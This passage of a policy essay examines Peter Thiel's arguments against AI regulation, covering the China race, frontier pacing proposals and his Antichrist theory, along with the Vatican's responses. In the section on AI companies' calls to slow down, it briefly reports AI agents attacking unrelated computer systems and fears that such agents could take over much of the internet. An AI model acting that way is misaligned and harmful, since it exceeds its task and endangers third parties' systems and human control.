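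Distillation also weakens Thiel's premise. Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn from if American companies released fewer of them, so slowing American development would slow Chinese development a little too. This effect would shrink as American companies got better at blocking distillation.

### Which rules slow the frontier

An American AI law could be strict without slowing the development of the most advanced models. Liability law, for instance, lets people sue a company that has harmed them. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A company facing such lawsuits would be more careful about what it sells, but it could keep training its next model.

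Audits take staff time and can reveal problems that a company has to fix. They needn't interrupt training unless the law makes the company wait for approval. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release, or even its training and internal use. A government with that power could delay a model for any length of time.

Limits on how AI is used, such as a ban on letting it make hiring decisions, affect the training of new models only by reducing developers' revenue. A law requiring human control of weapons would not slow the development of the most advanced models, but it might put the American armed forces at a disadvantage if China had no such law. Thiel could make a better argument from this example than from AI regulation in general.

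The proposal most clearly designed to slow frontier AI development is Amodei's suggestion in November that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper estimates that the delay would be modest because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

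| Rule | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Little direct effect, though companies may release models more cautiously |
| Audits | Small, unless training has to wait for approval |
| Limits on use | No direct effect, though companies may earn less to spend on research |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence arrives about 37 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
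| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence arrives about 126 days later (Gould and Bostock) |
| Government power to block training | As long as the government decides |

Gould and Bostock think 126 days is too little because Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but it is more than half of a seven-month lead. If the United States alone adopted a 60-day wait and Chinese developers did not slow down, China could catch up considerably. Thiel's premise is reasonable for this kind of rule. It is much weaker for liability, audits and limits on civilian use, which are closer to what Leo asks for.

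### A two-country example

A game theory example shows how helping China differs from harming the United States. Suppose each country can either race or hold back. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value of an outcome, first to the United States and then to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | If racing is fairly safe | If racing risks a serious accident |
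|---|---|---|
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only the United States holds back | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Only China holds back | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If racing is fairly safe, Thiel is right that one-sided American restraint would help China. When the United States alone stops racing, its payoff falls from 2 to 1 and China's rises from 2 to 4. The United States does better by racing whether China races (2 instead of 1) or holds back (4 instead of 3).

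China faces the same choice, so both countries race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Thiel's argument gives the United States good reason not to hold back alone, but not to reject an agreement that would bind both countries.

Thiel might reply that only relative power matters in a contest with the CCP, so an agreement that benefited both countries equally would gain the United States nothing. But by the same reasoning, a disaster that ruined both countries equally would not harm the United States, a conclusion few Americans would accept.

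### When racing risks an accident

Now suppose that rushed AI development is likely enough to cause a serious accident that a race is worth 0 to each country. If the United States alone holds back, the result is still worth 1 to it and 4 to China, so both countries do better than in a race. The fact that a policy helps China therefore no longer shows that it harms the United States.

China still does better than the United States in this outcome, and Americans could reasonably resent that. Each country would prefer that the other hold back, so each has a reason to insist that it will never slow down. This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other to see who swerves first.

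The conclusion depends on how likely an accident is. If a race without an accident is worth 2 to the United States and a race with one is worth −8, then a race is worth 2(1 − p) − 8p on average, or 2 − 10p, where p is the chance of an accident. At a 20% chance this comes to 0, as in the table. At 10% it comes to 1, which is what the United States gets by holding back alone. Above 10%, the United States does better to hold back even if China doesn't.

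This calculation is too favourable to restraint because it assumes that China, racing alone, would never cause an accident. If the probability of such an accident is q, holding back is worth 1 − 9q to the United States. When a race between the two countries carries a 20% risk of an accident, the United States gains by dropping out only if doing so lowers the risk to below about 11%.

American restraint might reduce the risk of an AI accident. American companies have the most capable models, so they are likely to reach dangerous ones first, and Chinese developers might hurry less if their rivals weren't pulling away. But if China would reach the same point seven months later and be just as careless, the United States would only have delayed the accident, and would have given up its lead. A person can therefore take the danger of AI seriously and still agree with Thiel that the United States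 shouldn't slow down alone.

### What verification adds

Both countries in the example would prefer joint restraint to a race, but neither can rely on the other's promise, because a country that secretly races while its rival holds back gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Verification, for example through inspections, makes cheating less attractive because a country that finds out it has been deceived can start racing again.

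Suppose that racing is fairly safe and the countries choose once a year whether to race. If one country cheats, inspectors catch it after a year, and the other country goes back to racing, the cheating country gets 4, 2 and 2 over three years, for a total of 8. It would have received 9 by keeping the agreement, or 12 if nobody had noticed the cheating. Verification can be useful without catching every violation immediately, but it has to be quick if a single year of cheating could give one side a permanent lead.

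In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He calls this the key step for making promises to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for its rivals. Such evaluators could help convince Beijing that American companies were slowing down, but Washington would learn nothing from them about Chinese companies unless China admitted evaluators too. In Shanghai, Xi offered no outside checks.

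Computing power is probably easier to verify than intentions. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors would at least know where to look. But a count of the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips don't appear in official records. Inspectors would also have to find out how the chips were being used, since the same data center can be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

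Political distrust makes an agreement harder still. A freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One might expect a warmer response if slowing American AI simply benefited China. Beijing may have suspected that the real purpose was to restrain Chinese companies, or it may have been posturing.

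### The AI companies' own calls to slow down

Thiel called the Pope a useful idiot on 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei, the head of a leading American AI company, had asked the whole industry to slow down. In his essay, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. An incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had also alarmed him. A large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

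Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take more time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is. The first step would be to place evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common standards and limits, and the last step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes this could be done without giving up the American lead.

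Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the Anthropic chief's call for an AI slowdown (CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026)). Tuddenham observes that Thiel's opposition to regulation increasingly sets him apart from the people building AI. They have an interest in regulation, which can protect the largest companies from competition, and agreeing with an essay does not commit them to anything. But they also know more than Thiel or Leo about how their systems behave, and they would lose a great deal if China overtook them.

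Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), which accuses him of promoting an AI cold war. Amodei and Thiel agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether the United States can safely slow down at all.

At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay revealing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely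 more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continued. The group expected a longer delay from the company's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It estimated that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the work. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers even 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after the second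 essay he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

If the estimate of two to three days is about right, Anthropic's delay barely helps China. It may even protect the American lead, since one of its main purposes was to improve the security of the company's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If Chinese spies stole those files, China could close much of a seven-month gap almost immediately. A law that made American companies slow down until their security improved might therefore hurt China, contrary to Thiel's prediction.

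### Others who worry about China

Many others share Thiel's fear that a slowdown would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the case in detail and approvingly cites Trump's view that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. He argues that China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months.

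His point about open models is a useful addition to Thiel's argument. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies, so a rule requiring developers to be able to recall a dangerous model would effectively ban American open models. Developing countries might then adopt Chinese ones. China could gain influence this way even if work on the most advanced American models didn't slow down.

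In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a serious problem for Thiel, because the more decisive he thinks advanced AI will be, the harder it is for him to dismiss the danger of losing control of it.

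Even people who want a much longer slowdown than Amodei's take the Chinese threat into account. Lifland argues that making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the CCP insisted on racing anyway, he would want American development to resume as slowly as possible "without losing to China".

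## Thiel's belief that AI regulation leads to world government

Unlike many people who fear a Chinese lead, Thiel would probably oppose limits on AI even if they bound China too, because he has a second objection that is both religious and political. He thinks fear of AI and other dangers could persuade people to accept a world government, and that this government would be the Antichrist.

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is an enemy of Christ who rules the world for a short time before it ends. The Bible contains only a few passages about him, and over the centuries Christians have suspected Nero, Napoleon, several popes and Franklin D. Roosevelt. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, an October 2024 interview with Peter Robinson, Thiel said the word could mean a type of person, a system such as communism, or the final dictator of a single world state. He gave that interview on the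 record, so it is better evidence of his reasoning than the private lectures that made the theory famous.

### From fear to a world state

Thiel's argument starts with the fear that the world could end. He points out that people in 1900 could not imagine weapons that might end it, but since 1945 they have had good reason to. He told Robinson that if the Antichrist came to power, it would be "by talking about Armageddon all the time". Armageddon is the final battle in the Book of Revelation, and Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe on that scale, including one caused by AI. In his argument, people who would not give up their freedom for slightly safer streets might give it up to prevent human extinction.

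Frightened people would then demand global control, because one country's ban on a dangerous technology does not stop others from developing it. Thiel and Robinson discussed *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper considers global governance and extremely effective policing as protection against technologies that make mass destruction easy. Thiel said applying this to AI would mean stopping anyone from programming it, so the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

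An authority that strong would be a world state, and Thiel thinks it would become a tyranny whatever its founders intended, because no rival could check it and its subjects could not leave. He compared it to "East Germany with no escape", and expects that taxes would be very high because nobody could move to avoid them. Leo's preference for local decisions would not reassure Thiel, who told Robinson that subsidiarity was good in theory but that problems such as nuclear weapons would always move to the top level.

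Each step is possible, but history gives little reason to expect all of them. People have feared nuclear war for 80 years without creating a world state. *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the November 2025 issue of the American religious journal First Things, describes a 1963 speech by John F. Kennedy as a revival of the dream of world government. In the same speech, Kennedy announced talks on a nuclear test ban. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They set up no world authority, and all three kept their weapons. *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes a similar point about the Paris climate agreement, which countries carry out through their own legislatures and courts, under governments that voters can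 remove.

Thiel could answer that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because governments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away but not a programmer writing code. For now, though, inspectors could find the data centers that train the most advanced models without monitoring anyone's computer. If dangerous models became cheap enough to train at home, governments might well want the surveillance he fears, and his argument would be much stronger.

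### Solovyov, Benedict XVI and the restraining power

Thiel's favourite literary source is *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900), by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who writes a bestseller about universal peace and prosperity. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that the Antichrist offers the Catholics, the Orthodox and the Protestants what each has always wanted, and most of them accept. Then an Orthodox elder asks him what he believes about Christ, and he has no answer. Thiel concludes that the Antichrist would seem kind and that his slogan would be "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

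But fear of technology plays no part in Solovyov's story. Thiel told Robinson that the story has a plot hole, because the Antichrist wins power through hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember. Thiel's explanation is that the Antichrist wins power through fear of Armageddon, so he added the step that matters most for AI himself. *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic that he and Wolfe discuss in First Things, is a closer match. In it, a billionaire industrialist fakes an alien invasion to frighten the United States and the Soviet Union into forming a world government.

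Thiel's other main source is Benedict XVI, who was pope from 2005 to 2013. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict believed he was living in the end times but seldom said so openly. They quote a 2015 letter in which he wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding", and a 2018 interview in which he complained that society punishes people who oppose its "anti-Christian creed". Benedict evidently took the subject seriously, but the passages they quote are about the loss of faith and hostility to Christianity, not regulating technology.

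Thiel and Wolfe also leave out Benedict's 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, which is hard to reconcile with Thiel's theory. *Caritas in Veritate* called for a "true world political authority" to manage the global economy, bring about disarmament and protect the environment, among other tasks. Benedict wanted law to limit this authority, but it would still have had far more power than anything Leo proposed when he presented *Magnifica Humanitas*. If supporting global governance makes a pope suspect, Benedict should worry Thiel more than Leo does.

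Thiel also relies on the idea of a restraining power. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians mentions a restrainer (*katechon* in Greek) that holds back the "man of sin", whom Christians usually identify with the Antichrist. A theologian writing for the University of Southern California's Dornsife College notes that Paul never explains what the restrainer is. Some early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and one-time Nazi who wrote about the restrainer in political terms.

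Thiel told Robinson that anti-communism had played this role during the Cold War by opposing a communist world state. He thinks the United States could be the restrainer today, but that it could also become the world state itself. The idea of America as the restrainer is the clearest link between his theology and his charge against Leo, because if American power holds back a world state, then anyone who weakens America brings that state closer, even unintentionally.

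### The lectures and the evidence for them

Thiel gave the first full series over four evenings in San Francisco in September and October 2025, for the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology world. The lectures were off the record, but somebody leaked recordings. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’*, in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, reports that its author checked transcripts against the audio and that three news organisations had also confirmed them, so the leaked text is probably reliable. *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, found much to agree with and calls the lectures "Surprisingly Libertarian" in its headline.

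Thiel may not have minded the leak, since he told one audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick" (Clarke, 2025, *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*).

In the leaked recordings, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He called such people "legionnaires of the Antichrist", which Lichtenberg takes to mean that they are unknowingly helping a future tyrant. Thiel later made a similar accusation against Leo, calling him a useful idiot for the CCP.

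Thiel spoke behind closed doors in Paris in January 2026, and Le Monde and Politico reported on the talks. According to Lichtenberg, Thiel connected the Antichrist with the "end of modernity", by which he meant that people were losing faith in reason, institutions and global cooperation.

He then took the lectures to Rome, where he began on 15 March in a Renaissance palace. The Advocate reported that guests needed an invitation and that the organisers banned media and recording devices. It also reported that Thiel had attacked Leo as a "woke American pope", so his hostility predated the encyclical by at least two months. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) names the organisers as the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, which has ties to Italy's far right, and the Cluny Institute, housed within the Catholic University of America.

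The National Catholic Reporter, citing the Associated Press, writes that after the lectures drew criticism, the Catholic universities initially associated with them denied any official involvement. *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (Chua-Eoan, 2026) mentions the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas, where Leo earned his doctorate, among those that distanced themselves.

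The July essay grew out of the Rome lectures, and some accounts of it are misleading. Thiel and Wolfe ask whether Benedict thought Pope Francis was the Antichrist, and they answer that Benedict "suspected somebody else", namely Hans Küng, a liberal Swiss theologian who wanted a shared ethic for all religions. Faggioli, however, wrote that Thiel left open whether Francis was the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe mention AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and they don't discuss Leo or AI regulation, though Lichtenberg presents the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator. Thiel covers AI regulation in the interviews and lectures.

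Thiel spoke in Nashville on four consecutive Mondays, from 28 September to 19 October, at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, a Masonic building. Motycka reports in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that the venue admitted no journalists, pens or notebooks to the first lecture, and that his newspaper had full recordings less than an hour after it ended. Three weeks and some six hours of lectures later, Motycka complained in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that Thiel had never produced an Antichrist.

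*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) gives a hostile account of the last two lectures. Thiel reportedly said that people trusted science until the atomic bomb frightened them, that governments then appointed managers to control the fear, and that these managers stopped progress. He also handed out cash to show that everyone wants financial freedom, which he expects the Antichrist to restrict.

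| Occasion | What the public accounts rest on |
|---|---|
| Hoover interview, October 2024 | Published video and transcript |
| San Francisco, September and October 2025 | Leaked recordings and transcripts |
| *First Things* essays, November 2025 and July 2026 | Thiel's own published text |
| Paris, January 2026 | Press reports of closed-door talks |
| Rome, March 2026 | Very little, apart from what Thiel wrote in the July essay |
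| Nashville, first two lectures | Leaked recordings |
| Nashville, last two lectures | Mainly the account of a hostile listener |

### The accusations in Nashville

Thiel made his new accusations against Leo in the first two Nashville lectures. Politico obtained recordings of them, which Tuddenham quotes. Thiel said that many people, including Leo and Barack Obama, know AI is unpopular and want to "leverage that to boost their own popularity". He thought Obama knew that the Democrats had no ideas but could "at least oppose AI". He said Leo had "needed something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals".

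Thiel is right that AI is politically unpopular. But Obama had urged Democrats to develop a clear plan for AI and wanted their 2028 presidential hopefuls to make it a central issue, which is different from opposing AI.

In the passages Tuddenham quotes, Thiel offers no evidence for his accusation about Leo's motives. The timing counts against it. Two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that AI was one reason he chose his name, and Francis had warned about AI before that. Leo was also already popular with American Catholics. The abuse scandals are real, and people can fairly ask whether he is doing enough about them. Thiel's claim would be more convincing if Leo had stopped talking about abuse when he took up AI, or if a Vatican official had described the encyclical as a way to change the subject.

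In Berlin, Thiel had described Leo as a useful idiot, someone who means well but doesn't see whom he is helping. In the Nashville lectures less than two weeks later, he said Leo chooses his causes to protect his reputation. The two charges are compatible, since someone can be shrewd about publicity and naive about China. But if Leo had picked AI only because it was popular, he would have had little reason to include the less popular parts of his letter, such as its criticism of the mines that supply AI hardware.

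*PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT WHO WANTS TO REGULATE* (Uniting Now, 2026), a partisan and second-hand account of the leaked lectures, reports that Thiel described the Antichrist as a hypothetical Democratic president who uses technology regulation to impose a world government. He does not seem to think that Leo is the Antichrist. He reportedly said that the Catholic Church would fail to resist, so Nashville should become the "Global Capital of Protestantism".

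Leo would be a poor candidate for Thiel's Antichrist, who talks about Armageddon all the time, because he told his audience at the launch not to fear AI. Amodei fits that part of the description better, since he warned in September that AI agents might soon be able to take over much of the internet.

### Will regulation fail or succeed?

Thiel's two arguments against AI regulation depend on opposite predictions. In Aspen he argued that China would ignore calls for restraint, so only Americans would slow down. In his lectures he warns that regulation could spread until one authority controls AI everywhere. Both can't happen at once, because an authority that controlled AI everywhere would also control it in China.

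His defenders can reply that the United States would fall behind if China refused to follow the rules, and that the world would move towards a single government if China agreed to follow them. These objections are consistent because they apply to different outcomes.

The less likely China is to accept binding global rules on AI, the less likely those rules are to lead to a world government. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China would accept them. Then the chance that they lead to a world government can't be more than 10%, and it is probably much lower, since most treaties don't. Thiel sounded almost certain in Aspen and Berlin that the CCP would not listen. If he is right, he has much less reason to worry about a world government, at least in the near future.

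The reply also leaves out other possible outcomes. China and France refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, and China tested its first atomic bomb the following year. The three nuclear powers that signed did not fall behind China in nuclear weapons, and no world government followed. An AI agreement could likewise set limited rules that some countries accept and others reject. The United States and China could also agree on a few rules, with each able to check the other's compliance and free to withdraw.

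Thiel himself has criticised this way of limiting the options. He objects to the slogan "one world or none", from a 1946 film about atomic weapons, because it makes world government look like the only alternative to destruction. He prefers to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", since both answers are plainly bad and people will look for a third. The same reasoning applies to a choice between Chinese supremacy and world government. He also told Robinson that the way to negotiate trade treaties is to send people who don't believe in free trade, because they will hold out for good terms. A government could likewise send people who distrust AI treaties to negotiate one.

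The two arguments fit together better if one outcome follows the other. American restraint could give China the lead in AI, and China could then use that lead to impose its rules on everyone. Thiel already regards communism as a possible world system, and he could point to the AI organisation that Xi announced in Shanghai. In this version, helping the CCP would also help the Antichrist. But Thiel would have to show that a lead in AI could give China control of the whole world, a much larger claim than that the encyclical might help China a little.

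In 2024 he suggested another possible sequence, in which the world state comes first and then fails. "Somehow the AI still goes mad", he told Robinson, and people get Armageddon anyway. This is a reason to doubt that a world government would make anyone safe, but it doesn't support the argument about China, because by then China would be part of the same state.

### The objection from business interest

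Thiel's critics point out that the Antichrist he describes would be bad for his investments. Lichtenberg argues that the theory gives a "cosmic mandate" to political commitments Thiel already had. Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, summarizes the San Francisco lectures as saying that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Thiel. VisuNews adds that Thiel does not say this outright but implies that his interests are also those of the West.

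David Gibson, director of the Center on Religion and Culture at Fordham University, applied the objection to Thiel's remark about Leo. He told the National Catholic Reporter that the remark showed what Thiel thinks of people who "dare to set any limits" on him. This would explain why Thiel objects to people as different as Leo, Thunberg and European Union officials. Gibson also suggested that Thiel may really be offended that China is ahead in AI. That is less convincing, because the best Chinese models are months behind the American ones.

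Other critics think Thiel fits his own description of the Antichrist. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, points to his wealth, his influence and his technology for helping governments watch their citizens. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel in a June 2025 podcast that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel answered that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. The villain of *Watchmen*, whom Thiel and Wolfe call "a type of Antichrist", is also a billionaire, and he puts his company's logo all over New York.

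But not all of Thiel's business interests give him a reason to oppose a world state. A state that monitored every keystroke would need a lot of surveillance software, some of which Palantir could expect to supply. A large stake in AI also doesn't always make people oppose regulation, since several heads of AI companies have called for it. Thiel also argued against limits on technology in 2009, long before the current AI boom.

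Some of Thiel's concerns don't depend on the Bible. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, sets out a secular version of his case. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and it was one of Thiel's targets in Nashville. The post argues that without economic growth, people fight over a fixed stock of resources, and that they should accept more risk from AI because it is the only technology likely to produce much growth soon. It is doubtful that AI is the only such technology.

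*Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, from the evangelical news organisation WORLD, defends Thiel's worry that planners could use human survival as a shield for their own ambitions. The worry is reasonable, because governments have often kept powers they acquired in an emergency. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has been his friend for almost 25 years, asks readers to consider Thiel's record, including his early bets on Facebook and Trump. That record is weak evidence that Thiel is right about the Antichrist, since it mainly shows success in choosing investments.

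Lichtenberg's more practical complaint is that the theory ends the debate. If the people who want to regulate AI are the Antichrist's foot soldiers, nobody can discuss a particular rule with them in good faith. Thiel was more careful in 2024, when he told Robinson that there was nothing wrong with peace and safety, that AI and similar technologies were dangerous, and that people should worry about both catastrophe and tyranny. On that view, people would have to judge each proposal by how much power it concentrates and how easily voters could reverse it. An American law that lets people sue AI companies for harm would concentrate very little power, and Congress could repeal it.

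## How the Vatican, Catholic writers and politicians responded

The Vatican has not answered Thiel publicly. It gave CNN no comment in July, and in September it did not reply to Politico or Business Insider, as Constantin reports. Leo has made no known public remark about Thiel since Aspen. A cardinal or Vatican diplomat may have commented in a little-noticed interview, but Constantin and Hale mention only unanswered requests for comment.

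### What Leo has said since

Leo tends to avoid personal disputes. In April, the month Trump called him weak on crime, he said it was "not in my interest at all" to debate the president (Associated Press, *Pope Leo XIV says it's 'not in my interest at all'*, 2026). He had even less reason to debate Thiel, an investor, and a reply would have put Thiel's accusation back in the headlines.

He does criticise technology executives, though. On 28 September, four days after the Berlin interview came out, he spoke to reporters on his flight home from France. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that he was sceptical of news that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia saw a way to build guardrails into some AI models. Leo pointed out that the same man opposes limits and government regulation.

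On that flight a reporter also asked Leo what the United States and China especially should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. Thiel's whole argument is about those two countries, so this was a good opportunity to answer him. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* quotes Leo as replying that it was a problem "we need to sit down and talk about". He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to keep meeting. In the remarks Winfield quotes, he doesn't say whether he expects China's leaders to take part, or what Americans should do if they refuse. His answer fits the encyclical's emphasis on diplomacy, but it doesn't answer Thiel's objection.

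Leo's headline-making remark that experts' fears about AI are not "fake news" was aimed at Trump rather than Thiel. Trump had told the UN General Assembly the week before that such fears were a hoax. Thiel doesn't hold that view, at least not consistently, since he said in 2024 that AI was dangerous. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*, reports that Leo also told reporters he was not "in panic mode" and slept at night.

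Leo made a statement more relevant to Thiel's argument on 30 October, when he told AI researchers and experts at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles for AI into practice (Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026)). This went further than his address at the launch in May, which proposed no new agency. He gave no sign of having Thiel in mind, but institutions that worked in both the United States and China would answer the complaint about one-sided restraint while strengthening Thiel's objection about world government.

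### The Vatican's work on AI

The Vatican was active on AI between May and October, and some of its work could look like a response to Thiel. Constantin, for example, says the Vatican did not answer requests for comment, then writes that it "has since expanded its AI campaign" with a new association, AI4Peace. A reader could easily take the association for an answer to the Berlin interview.

The dates rule this out. The association came out of a symposium on AI and conflict at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome, which ended two days before the interview appeared. Rome Call's *AI4Peace 2026* (2026), the organisers' call for papers, set a 24 May deadline for abstracts, the day before Leo presented the encyclical and more than a month before Aspen.

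The symposium was only partly a Vatican event. *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the Italian office of the UN's University for Peace as the main organiser, working with the Lateran and the Pontifical Academy for Life. Leo did not attend, but an official of the academy read out a short message from him saying that AI development needs "a vision inspired by wisdom and charity". The organisers plan to repeat the symposium every two years, and the association is meant to be permanent.

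One of the speakers was Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who often criticises Washington's policy towards China. The programme also included the writer Jeremy Rifkin and the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy. Inviting Sachs is very weak evidence that the hosts side with Beijing, though someone who already suspected the Vatican of leaning that way might cite the invitation. The association has no power over AI developers in any country.

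Other initiatives started before Thiel spoke, or probably did. Leo approved a commission on AI drawn from several Vatican departments on 12 May, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In mid-July the Vatican hosted the gathering that produced the Nobel laureates' declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026). More than 200 people signed the text, which called on the world to "disarm the next arms race", according to Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). Planning for the gathering probably began before Thiel's remark in Colorado, since two weeks would have been too short to bring together so many prominent people.

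The Vatican's first major statement on AI after CNN's report came six days later, on 8 July. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) greeted the AI for Good summit in Geneva and introduced a video about the encyclical. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and most senior diplomat, signed the message. Vatican City State (2026) describes its theme as the Holy See's openness to dialogue. China is a member of the UN agency that runs the summit, so the Vatican was at least presenting the encyclical where Chinese officials might hear about it.

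In August Leo warned a group of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new "form of domination" and that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*. Of all these events, this one comes closest to what Thiel fears, because legislators can turn a pope's advice into law, and those in democracies are the most likely to try. The day after the Berlin interview, Leo was in Paris for the first papal visit to UNESCO in more than four decades. He made a less political argument there, that AI can correlate data but can't tell people what life means, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*.

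### JD Vance

Vance is a Catholic whose career and conversion both owe a lot to Thiel, so many people wanted to know how he would respond. Hale wrote on 25 September that the vice president had said nothing. Hale says Vance was silent in November 2025, when the first reports of the Antichrist lectures appeared, and again after Aspen and Berlin. Hale is a Democrat who has run for Congress and clearly enjoys embarrassing Vance, but a single quotation from Vance on the subject would disprove his claim.

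Vance had opportunities to address Thiel's charge, including a wide-ranging conversation in July with Bishop Robert Barron, a well-known American Catholic broadcaster. They discussed Leo and Catholic social teaching, according to Catholic Culture's *Bishop Barron, VP Vance discuss political philosophy*. Hale mentions no discussion of the charge.

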